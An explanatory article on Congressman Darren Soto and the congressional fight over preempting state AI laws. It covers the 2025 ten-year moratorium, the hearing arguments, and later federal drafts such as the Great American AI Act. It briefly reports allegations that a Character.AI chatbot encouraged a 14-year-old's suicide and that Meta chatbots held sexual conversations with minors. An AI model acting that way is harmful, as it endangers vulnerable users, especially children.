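# Darren Soto on AI regulation, innovation and federal preemption of state laws

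## Soto's committee and the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws

Darren Soto is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from central Florida. He served in both chambers of the Florida legislature before winning his seat in 2016, and he now sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which drafts much of the House's legislation on AI and data privacy. Since 2025 the committee has argued over whether the federal government should stop states from applying their own AI laws. Soto has taken part mainly through votes and short remarks at hearings.

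By the spring of 2025, Congress had passed neither a comprehensive AI law nor a general privacy law, and states were writing their own. Colorado had enacted the first broad state AI act a year earlier, with most of its provisions due to take effect in February 2026, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Companies that operate nationwide complained that they would have to follow a patchwork of differing state laws.

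Soto's seat was in doubt for a week in November 2026. His old district ran from eastern Orlando past Kissimmee and was solidly Democratic, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Democrat Darren Soto wins reelection to U.S. House* (2024). Florida redrew the map in 2026, and CBS News' *Dan Green wins crowded GOP primary in Florida's 9th District* (2026) described the new district as heavily favoring Republicans. It now reaches into seven counties. Orange and Osceola, the two nearest Orlando, cast less than a third of the Republican primary vote, according to the Florida Division of Elections' *2026 Primary Election* (2026) results. Soto still beat the Republican nominee, Dan Green. The Associated Press called the race on November 10, according to WFTV's *Ryan Elijah and Darren Soto win local congressional races* (2026). As of early December 2026 he remains in office, and the Office of Congressman Darren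 Soto lists votes as recent as December 3. He will begin his sixth term in January 2027.

On the Energy and Commerce Committee, Soto sits on the Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade subcommittee, which handles consumer protection and privacy, and the Communications and Technology subcommittee, which handles telephone, broadband and the internet. House rules give the full committee jurisdiction over interstate and foreign commerce generally. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, which almost always includes an AI product sold across the country. It also makes a valid federal law supreme over a conflicting state law, so Congress can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. A bill to preempt state AI laws for the sake of a national market therefore normally starts in this committee, as does a national privacy bill such as the SECURE Data Act, although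 the full House and the Senate decide whether to pass them.

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a federal minimum and let states go further, or set a single standard that states may not exceed. The 2025 proposal, known as the moratorium, was unusual because it contained no federal standard. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, whether or not Congress wrote its own rules in that time.

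### A ban on state laws inside a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had proposed the idea in May 2024 as a "learning period" for AI legislation, according to Hendrix (2025) in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the phrase at a hearing in early May 2025 and asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year version. On May 11, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of Energy and Commerce, released legislative text that included a ten-year moratorium.

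The provision was subsection (c) of section 43201. In the wording that Hendrix reproduced, it barred states and localities from enforcing their laws and rules on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems" for ten years after enactment. Because it barred only enforcement, state laws would have stayed on the books and legislatures could have passed new ones, but nobody could have applied them during that period.

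The proposal exempted laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI or to streamline permits and procurement. It also exempted laws of general applicability, such as a ban on fraud, which cover AI without singling it out, provided that they treated AI systems the same as other systems doing comparable work. These exemptions left much open to interpretation. Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado senior assistant attorney general, told IAPP that the proposal would block not only Colorado's AI act but also parts of its privacy act, including consumers' right to opt out of automated decisions. He thought the state might still be able to pursue some of the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice if it left the automated system out of the complaint.

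The rest of section 43201 gave the Department of Commerce $500 million, available through fiscal year 2035, to modernize federal information technology with commercial AI. Pairing this funding with a suspension of state AI laws makes little sense without taking Senate procedure into account.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and come to a final vote. Republicans, who held fewer than 60 seats in 2025, could instead use budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that tells committees how far to change spending or revenue. Each committee then writes its part, and the Budget Committee combines the parts into one bill. Under the Byrd rule, which is meant to keep ordinary legislation out of these bills, a senator may object to a provision that has no real budgetary purpose, including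 one whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other policy. If the objection is upheld, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

The ban on enforcing state laws was easier to defend because it was attached to an appropriation. In an analysis that Hendrix quoted, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, IAPP's managing director in Washington, set out the argument that the government could not modernize its systems efficiently if a patchwork of state laws slowed the spread of commercial AI. He expected critics to find this contrived. Guthrie put it more simply, saying that the ban would "protect the integrity of this project". The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislatures of both parties, replied that the provision violated the Byrd rule. The connection between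 the ban and the spending looks thin, since the $500 million would have bought computer systems for one federal department to manage, while the ban would have reached state rules on how private firms use AI in hiring or lending.

### The committee votes of May 13 and 14

Accounts of what the committee did next give two tallies, 29 to 24 and 30 to 24, which come from different votes. The committee's majority staff had split its part of the bill into four subtitles, on energy, environment, communications and health, and members voted on each in turn, with no single vote on the whole. The official action sheet, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), shows that the communications subtitle, which contained the moratorium, passed by 29 to 24. The 30 to 24 vote was on the health subtitle, at the end of a session that ran from Tuesday afternoon to Wednesday afternoon.

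Before the vote on the communications subtitle, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. It failed 24 to 29. The two votes are easy to confuse because a member who opposed the moratorium would have voted yes on the amendment and no on the subtitle.

Soto almost certainly voted for Pallone's amendment and against the subtitle, though this is inferred because the action sheet gives totals without names. An unsigned summary of the session, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), lists him among the members who supported the amendment and describes the vote on the subtitle as falling along party lines. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) also reported "united Democratic opposition". The totals are consistent with both accounts, since the committee had 24 Democrats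 and the losing side had 24 votes each time.

The amendment is a better guide to Soto's view of the moratorium than the vote on the communications subtitle, because he had reasons unrelated to AI to vote against the subtitle. It also ordered the government to auction at least 600 megahertz of radio spectrum, and Democrats objected to spending the proceeds, which Pallone put at $88 billion, on tax cuts. Soto had spoken that day for a different amendment, which would have used auction money to modernize the 911 emergency system.

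Even the vote on the amendment does not establish Soto's position on preemption. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the same amendment while allowing that preemption might be appropriate for AI; he opposed the length of the ban. Soto's argument, that states should be free to act until Congress does, was also about timing.

### From the House floor to the Senate

The bill nearly stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. On May 16 the House Budget Committee, on which Soto does not sit, voted it down when several Republicans demanded deeper spending cuts. The committee met again late on Sunday, May 18, and approved it 17 to 16, with four members voting present (House Budget Committee, *Record of Committee Vote*, 2025).

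House Republicans then revised the moratorium to cover state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems and automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The reference to interstate commerce tied the ban to Congress's constitutional power to regulate that commerce. The revision also exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. An Energy and Commerce spokesperson told IAPP that the committee had consulted consumer protection groups, and that the changes mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. Under the revised text, a state could still have prosecuted someone for a crime committed with AI, but could not have brought a civil case under a statute like Colorado's, which treats a breach as a consumer protection violation. The ban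 therefore still covered the main kind of state AI regulation.

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium removed before the bill reached the floor, but the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, turned her down. *H.R. 1* (2025), a page by the House Rules Committee Democrats, shows that the committee sent the bill to the House under a closed rule, which meant members could not offer amendments on the floor. Soto and the other representatives never had a chance to vote on the moratorium by itself in the full House.

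The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on the morning of May 22 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), which lists the vote under the legislative day that began the previous morning, records 212 Democrats against and none in favor. Soto voted against it. The next day, the National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races, began running advertisements against him for his vote. In the press release announcing them, the committee attacked him over taxes and benefits for immigrants (NRCC, 2025). His floor vote is also weak evidence of his views on AI, since a Democrat had many reasons to oppose a bill that cut Medicaid and rewrote the tax code.

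In the Senate, Cruz replaced the flat ban with a condition on funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, through which the federal government pays states to extend high-speed internet service. After redrafting, the condition applied to a new sum of $500 million for that program, separate from the $500 million that the House had set aside for federal computer systems. To receive a share, a state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. This gave the provision a firmer link to the budget, and it survived the parliamentarian's review under the Byrd rule.

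The proposal failed in the Senate. In late June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety laws and for laws protecting performers' names and likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost the argument.

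The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 to 50. The House agreed to the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 to 214, and President Trump signed it on July 4, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Soto again voted against the bill, which no longer affected state AI laws.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the department considered onerous and to attach conditions to some broadband money. An executive order cannot preempt state law the way an act of Congress can. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome but leave generally applicable state laws in place.

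## The case for the moratorium and the committee Democrats' objections

On May 21, 2025, a week after the committee approved the moratorium and a day before the House passed the bill containing it, the Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. Members spent much of it arguing about the moratorium, and *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025) contains their remarks. The moratorium's main defenders were Guthrie; Thierer, who appeared as a witness; and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte had chaired the House's bipartisan, 24-member AI task force, which reported in December 2024.

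### The supporters' argument

Supporters of the moratorium gave the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in the first five months of 2025 as the reason for acting quickly. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, Thierer asked members to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who wants to build an AI application and faces hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. He told the subcommittee that even the term "artificial intelligence" meant different things in different state bills.

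Democrats called the moratorium a gift to Big Tech. Obernolte answered that large companies can afford to follow many sets of state rules, and that he wanted to protect "two innovators in a garage" who cannot. Marc Bhargava, a managing director at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, had founded a digital assets company that operated under different rules in different states. He said it struggled against a larger competitor that had the lawyers and compliance staff to deal with them. Bhargava wanted a single national framework, but he also warned that having no guardrails could do real harm. Obernolte counted him as a supporter with caveats.

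Guthrie was more concerned with China. He argued that the United States would lose its lead if it chose to "regulate like Europe or California regulates". He said at the hearing that some regulation was appropriate but that the European Union's AI Act went too far, and he cited an estimate that complying with just one of its requirements costs a company 330,000 euros. Bhargava estimated that Chinese models were then 85 to 90 percent as good as the best American ones. Because models were changing every three to six months, he thought that even a short delay would be harmful.

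Thierer also cited as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce and internet access, and a 2004 law that held back regulation of commercial human spaceflight while that market was young. He credited the light regulation of the 1990s with much of the later success of American technology companies.

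The 1998 act is a weaker precedent than he suggested. It blocked certain taxes, whereas the moratorium would have blocked nearly any civil rule aimed at AI, including safety and disclosure requirements. Congress also made the internet tax ban permanent in 2016, which does little to reassure those who feared a temporary ban on state AI laws would become permanent.

Supporters denied that the moratorium would leave people unprotected, because states could still enforce generally applicable laws. Thierer's examples included laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products. He pointed out that the heads of four federal enforcement agencies had said in 2023 that their existing powers covered automated systems, and that the Massachusetts attorney general had said much the same about state law in 2024. Obernolte told critics to read the bill, which he said would let states keep enforcing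 any consumer protection law that did not specifically target AI.

Hendrix reported that, in the days around the committee vote, Thierer described a moratorium on new state laws that would leave existing ones alone. The House text went further and also suspended AI-specific laws that states had already passed.

Obernolte presented the moratorium as a way to make Congress act. "No one wants this to be 10 years", he said, and he would love to see it last only months. He said the 10-year term was meant to show everyone that they had to negotiate. In his account, states had legislated first on privacy and then become the chief opponents of a federal law that would displace their own. He feared the same thing would happen with AI if Congress let states build up their own systems.

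### Bills introduced and laws in force

The 1,000 figure refers to bills introduced, but companies have to comply only with those that become law. At the hearing, Obernolte correctly said that legislators had introduced a thousand bills, but moments later he spoke of big companies coping with "a thousand different state laws". Thierer and Guthrie themselves mentioned bills that had not become law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a major AI bill in 2024, and Virginia's governor had vetoed another.

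Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of large technology companies, told the subcommittee that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). A law that punishes people for making or spreading deepfakes adds much less to a software company's compliance work than a law like Colorado's, which regulates AI systems. The total number of bills is therefore a poor measure of how many conflicting duties a startup would have faced.

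In May 2025, the patchwork of state laws was still largely a prediction, because some of the most demanding laws, including Colorado's, had not yet taken effect. Treon reports in *House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* that California's requirement that developers publish documentation of their training data was due to start in 2026.

Nobody at the hearing could say how much contradictory state laws would cost. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce for data on their financial effect. Heather, who supported the moratorium, cited the European figure of 330,000 euros and said he did not know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law. The lack of data is understandable because the law was not yet in force, but it means the case for urgency rested on expectation and on testimony like Bhargava's.

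The supporters' best evidence probably came from Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis. He had signed his state's AI act in 2024 while warning that it would create a complex compliance regime. A year later he asked Congress to preempt the act and endorsed the moratorium, though a spokesman said he would prefer a shorter one of two to four years.

### The Democrats' objections

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed with the moratorium's supporters that a patchwork of state laws "is not good for innovation, for business or consumers", but she objected to the moratorium as a remedy. Several of her colleagues took a similar position.

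Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, criticized Republicans for voting to suspend state regulation before they had a federal framework to replace it. Kim Schrier of Washington State agreed, and said Congress should first pass essential national protections "and then deal with preemption". Her position leaves room for a federal law that displaces state laws, as long as people are not left without protection in the meantime.

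Supporters answered that general laws would fill the gap. Kak replied that those laws would leave ordinary people to seek a remedy through slow and expensive litigation after they had been harmed. In an opening statement read by Schrier, Pallone asked who would enforce even a new federal AI law when the Trump administration was firing technical experts and cutting the agencies' resources. His question also weakens Thierer's appeal to the federal agencies' 2023 statement, because the officials who signed it had served under President Biden.

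Still, Castor overstated the proposal's reach when she called it a moratorium on "all AI regulation at the state level", because it exempted general laws. The rules states would have lost were those written specifically for AI, such as a duty to tell people when an automated system helps decide whether they get a job.

In his statement, Pallone also used the work of Obernolte's own task force to argue against the moratorium. Republicans had been citing the task force's 273-page report and its 85 recommendations as a sign that Congress was ready to make national policy. Pallone said the report offered broad concepts but no detailed legislation. By his account, its chapter on preemption acknowledged benefits and drawbacks, recommended that Congress study the question, and advised precise definitions and scope if Congress did preempt state AI laws. The moratorium instead covered any AI or automated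 decision system. When Obernolte spoke, he did not respond to this point, but he called for Congress to enact some of what the task force had discussed. The advice Pallone described is compatible with preemption but hard to reconcile with a ban this broad.

Trahan disputed Obernolte's claim that a pause would push Congress to act, calling the pause "another disincentive for us to act urgently". Both cited the failure to pass a federal privacy law to support their arguments. Obernolte blamed states that wanted to keep their own laws, while Trahan blamed lobbying by technology companies and the Republican leaders who had given in to it. Soto, speaking later at the same hearing, also cited Congress's slowness as a reason for states to act.

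Trahan has the stronger argument. Companies wanted a federal law largely to escape conflicting state rules, and the moratorium would have freed them from those rules without requiring anything of them in return. The pressure would have fallen on people who wanted AI regulation, since they would have had no AI-specific state rules to rely on until Congress acted. Obernolte may be right that states defend laws they have already written. But if he wanted the pause to last only months, the bill did not need a ten-year ban, and it had no provision to end the ban early if Congress passed a national framework.

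Other objections concerned particular state protections. At the markup, where committee members amended and voted on the bill, Doris Matsui of California called the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers". She pointed to California laws against harms that federal law did not clearly cover. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who had served on the AI task force, said that one in eight teenagers knew someone targeted by sexually exploitative deepfakes. WAMC's *Federal GOP-led measure could block New York from implementing AI regulations* reports that she also named New York legislation that would require chatbots to detect expressions of self-harm and refer users to support. She said this legislation "would be wiped out" by the moratorium.

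Castor again raised the danger to children at the hearing. She described a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and young users, and said that 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose the ban. Evans, a former police officer, then asked Thierer whether states could still keep children safe under the bill. Thierer said they could, using technology-neutral laws.

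His answer does not cover Ocasio-Cortez's example, a rule requiring chatbot companies to watch for signs of self-harm. Such a rule is specifically about AI, so the exemption for general laws would not have protected it. Schrier's main example, state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, was better protected because the House's revised text exempted criminal penalties.

Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was less open to compromise on timing. She said the right length for a pause on regulation was "zero time".

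### The Great American AI Act

A year later, on June 4, 2026, Trahan and Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a preemption proposal they had written together. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, backed its release, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Soto was not among them, but that alone does not show that he opposed it. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI policy would last only "if it’s written by both parties".

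The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies use or deploy AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's training-data law and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. It would also "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards that replaced those state laws.

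Unlike the moratorium, the draft came with federal duties:

- **Safety frameworks.** Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.
- **Audits.** Federally licensed independent organizations would check these developers' compliance twice a year.
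- **Incident reports.** Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and 24 hours to report an imminent risk.
- **Penalties.** A developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day.

Several of the 2025 objections no longer apply to this draft, or apply less strongly. The law that displaced state rules would also set federal ones, as Schrier had asked. The scope is closer to the precision that Pallone said the task force had recommended. The preemption and the powers of the federal center that licenses the auditors would both lapse after three years, giving Congress a reason to return to the subject. Trahan's part in writing the draft shows that her objection in 2025 was to the moratorium's form. The same is true of Peters, who conceded at the time that preemption might be appropriate.

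It is less clear whether the draft answers the objections of Castor, Matsui and Ocasio-Cortez, who had defended particular state protections. It appears not to preempt state rules on how companies deploy chatbots, which would address much of their concern. But development and use may be hard to separate. If a company can meet a state's self-harm rule only by changing how it trains its model, it could argue that the state is regulating development.

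Other Democrats rejected the draft on the day of its release. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, co-chairs of the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, said in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A month later, Lieu again objected to the terms, saying that a ceiling on state laws would need "a very strong federal standard" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) had taken a harder position in March, when it urged the commission to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws altogether.

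Outside Congress, technology companies praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it, according to the Miami Herald's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort but called the audit rules aggressive. The White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

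On July 23 the same six members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It keeps the safety duties for frontier developers and narrows the preemption further. According to BillTrack50, states could not impose new risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting obligations on developers, but they would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. Peters said advice from researchers and civil society groups had made the bill better than the June draft. Subramanyam called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed something it could pass.

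House leaders sent the bill to Energy and Commerce and to the Science Committee. That referral was still the latest action in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. By early December, there was no sign that the House had voted on the FRONTIER Act or the wider draft. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

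## Soto on AI: protect children, keep the tools usable, let states act meanwhile

Soto spoke directly after Obernolte at the May 21, 2025, hearing, a week after backing Pallone's amendment to delete the moratorium. His five minutes are probably his fullest statement on who should regulate AI and how. They appear in the official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026).

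### Why states should act in the meantime

Soto began by saying that AI makes workers and businesses more productive when they use it correctly and could help with some of the hardest scientific problems. As an example, he credited an Energy Department supercomputer with finding the antiviral drug remdesivir during the pandemic, but the drug company Gilead had developed it years earlier. He was not asking Congress to keep AI away from businesses.

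He then conceded, as supporters of preemption often argue, that because his committee deals with interstate commerce, its job is to write "a law that suits the whole Nation".

Soto thought Congress was not doing that job. It could occasionally pass a bipartisan technology bill, such as the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without the subject's consent. But bills on privacy, social media, autonomous vehicles and AI were "taking forever", so he saw a key role for states "in the meantime". He blamed difficulty in the Senate and said Republican leaders had blocked bills "at the last second", including a privacy bill the year before. Under those conditions, he said, a moratorium on state laws "makes it untenable as we are trying to have some reforms". He seems to have meant that Congress should not stop states from acting while it fails to act itself.

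Soto defended state AI laws only as a stopgap, on the grounds that Congress is slow. By that reasoning, the case for them weakens once Congress passes a national law, though he did not say whether that law should override stricter state rules or only set a minimum. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat who spoke soon after Soto, came closer to seeing states as the right place to regulate AI permanently. He wanted targeted laws, mostly federal, "without blanket deregulation or preemption", and said states should continue to lead where appropriate.

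Soto named no state AI law, in Florida or elsewhere, that the moratorium would have suspended, so he did not show what states were contributing while Congress delayed.

### The Setzer case and Kak's remedies

Soto's example of harm came from his own region. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in 2024 after conversations with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that it had encouraged him to take his life, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. She also sued Google, and in January 2026 she agreed to settle with both companies on undisclosed terms.

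At the May hearing, Soto called the case "a tragic story of an AI chatbot gone wrong" and asked Kak what Congress should do to protect children while keeping the right balance. He also told Kak, who was there as a policy witness, that he was sorry for her loss, apparently mistaking her for a relative of the boy.

She replied that nobody can remedy such a harm after the fact, so the law has to prevent it. Her most urgent proposal was "targeted red lines" to ensure that companies never build applications that exploit children in this way. She also wanted chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine and to remind them periodically. Data minimization, which limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, would help keep people's most sensitive thoughts from becoming "fodder" for technology companies. Beyond these rules, she wanted Congress to address a business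 model that depends on behavioral targeting and on keeping users engaged no matter the consequences.

Soto summarized her answer as "disclosure, certain rules of the road of what you can and can't do", and said the committee needed to accomplish this. He did not address her points about data or the business model in that exchange, nor did he say which products or practices he would forbid.

The Setzer case supports preventive rules better than it supports Soto's objection to the moratorium. Garcia sued for wrongful death, which falls under general law, so the moratorium would probably not have blocked her claim. Kak argued that if general rules and existing agencies were enough, companies would not be releasing so many similar products. If she is right, chatbots need specific rules, which states could not have enforced under the moratorium.

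### Rules that Congress would have to keep revising

Soto did not expect Congress to write good AI rules at the first attempt. "We may never get it right", he said, and he thought lawmakers might have to reform them constantly. He said Section 230, a 1996 provision that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, had made sense when the internet was new, and he cited it as an example of Congress's inaction since.

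The example of Section 230 supports Soto's argument more strongly than he explained. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so states cannot simply fix the provision themselves when Congress neglects it. The moratorium risked limiting states in a similar way if Congress failed to act on AI.

But the national AI law that Soto wants could displace state rules and then go stale in the same way. His approach would seem to need either an expiry date, like the three-year limit in the Great American AI Act, or room for states to go further. He asked for neither at the hearing. He closed by saying he believed there was "a healthy spot" between protecting children from AI's abuses and letting every small business and worker in his area use it.

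### Bilirakis's reply

Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, answered that "it goes both ways". He said the committee had approved a national privacy bill a couple of terms earlier, when Democrats ran the House, and that Democratic leaders had blocked it. He acknowledged mistakes on both sides and urged the parties to get privacy and AI legislation "across the finish line".

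This was a fair correction to Soto's account of who was to blame, but it does little to weaken his main argument, which depends only on Congress being slow. If leaders of both parties have blocked privacy bills, a change of majority might not end the delay, and people have more reason to want state protections in the meantime.

The reply supports Obernolte's argument in one respect. Democratic leaders had objected that the earlier bill would not guarantee the protections Californians already had under state law, which fits his warning about states defending their own laws. Soto did not address the possibility that the "meantime" in which he would let states act could grow longer because they use it well.

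### Missing rules as a problem for business

At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on autonomous vehicles on June 26, 2025, Soto again complained about congressional inaction, this time from the perspective of a company that wanted to deploy AI. According to the committee's transcript, he described his work with Beep, which runs driverless shuttles in Lake Nona, in his district. Beep had needed waivers from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Soto called the waiver system "kind of gray" and said "a lack of rules and an inaction by Congress" did not help. By contrast, he said, the Federal Aviation Administration had issued rules for flying taxis, and Orlando's airport was already preparing an area for them.

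In this case Soto wanted federal rules so that a local business would know what it was allowed to do. Bhargava had told the committee something similar about startups. The example makes Soto's talk of balance more credible, because he could point to a company held back by a lack of regulation.

Soto attributed the delay to the Trump administration as well as Congress, saying the administration had cut half the staff in the regulator's autonomous vehicle office. He asked whether the agency could write rules under its existing powers. Jeff Farrah, who represented the autonomous vehicle industry, said it had "a tremendous amount of latitude" to do so but had historically been slow. Farrah also said states should decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads and what insurance they need, while the federal government should set standards for design and performance. Soto did not comment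 on that division of responsibilities. Twenty-six states had already passed laws allowing deployment.

A bill to supply the missing rules, the SELF DRIVE Act, advanced in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. It would establish federal regulations for autonomous vehicles and limit the authority of state and local governments (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. Soto probably voted no too, but the only evidence is that the 11 no votes match the number of Democrats on the vehicle safety subcommittee in 2025. If he did, he may have objected to the bill's safety provisions rather than its limits on states.

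Soto's idea of helping AI businesses also extends beyond regulation, to tariffs and immigration. At a hearing on June 4, 2025, Matsui and Yvette Clarke of New York attacked the moratorium, while Soto did not mention it. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), he asked Ronnie Vasishta, a senior vice president at the chip company Nvidia, how tariffs affected the manufacture of advanced chips. Vasishta said this was outside his field. When Soto asked about visas for skilled immigrants, Vasishta said that access to global talent was "absolutely essential" for American growth.

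Soto also defended the CHIPS Act, which he said provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing, and criticized a 135-day delay in the federal program to extend broadband to rural areas. These were partly local concerns, since his district then included NeoCity, a technology site in Kissimmee that makes chips, and farming areas with poor internet service. None of these measures depends on whether states may regulate AI, so he could favor faster AI development without accepting the moratorium.

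### Chatbots and children

At a December 2, 2025 hearing on 19 bills about children's safety online, Soto went beyond asking for disclosure and said that Congress needed to "limit kids' access to chatbots", according to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *House Hearing on Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online*, which mistakenly labels him a Republican. He returned to the Setzer case and praised the SAFE Bots Act. He said it would call for AI policies to prevent harm, require disclosure that a chatbot is AI, and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. His description of the bill is the clearest indication of what he meant by rules of the road.

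Mullin pointed out that the same bill may lead companies to collect sensitive data, because they would have to verify users' ages to treat minors differently. Mullin thought chatbots should not impersonate licensed professionals to users of any age, and a rule that covered everyone would not require age checks. Soto had called for guardrails on both chatbots and children's privacy, but he did not say how he would reconcile the two.

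He also said nothing about preemption, although Pallone had just warned that many of the bills would broadly displace related state laws, and Castor had said Congress should not put a ceiling on children's protections. Soto did speak favorably of a Florida law restricting social media use by children under 14 and requiring parental consent at 14 and 15, and he noted that it had recently survived an appeal. The law does not regulate AI as such, but it is an example of a state acting while Congress debates. His remarks in May had included no such example.

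Soto spent much of his time on enforcement. Trump had fired the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and Soto asked how this would affect laws meant to protect children. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told him "laws are only as good as their enforcement mechanisms". She feared that a politicized commission would favor some companies and punish others.

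Her answer suggests that state attorneys general would still be important after Congress passes a national law if the federal agency is weak or partisan. Soto seemed to accept this when he listed them alongside the FTC as enforcers of the SAFE Bots Act. However, his remarks show support only for letting states enforce federal rules, which is a smaller concession than letting them write their own.

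### Soto's own bills

Soto's own bills demand much less of AI companies. At the December hearing he spoke in support of the Promoting a Safe Internet for Minors Act, which he leads with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. It would direct the FTC to run national education campaigns for parents, teachers, platforms and minors.

His main AI bill, the Consumer Safety Technology Act, would require the Consumer Product Safety Commission to run a pilot using AI for at least one of four tasks: tracking injuries, identifying hazards, monitoring the sale of recalled products, or spotting imports that break the rules. The commission would consult outside experts, manufacturers, retailers and safety groups, then report to Congress within a year of the pilot's end on how much AI had helped, according to FedScoop's *Consumer product regulators’ AI pilot bill clears House*. The bill also orders a study of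 blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, and its use against fraud.

Soto said "the crooks are already using AI", and he wanted "the cops on the beat" to have it too. In *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act*, Boyle (2025), a member of the commission, welcomed the attention to AI's potential to keep dangerous products away from consumers.

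The bill fits the optimistic half of Soto's argument, that AI makes organizations more effective. It would not have required anything of a company like Character.AI. The House passed it 336 to 36 on July 14, 2025, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 191* (2025). Its modest aims help explain why so few members opposed it, even though the House could not agree on broader rules.

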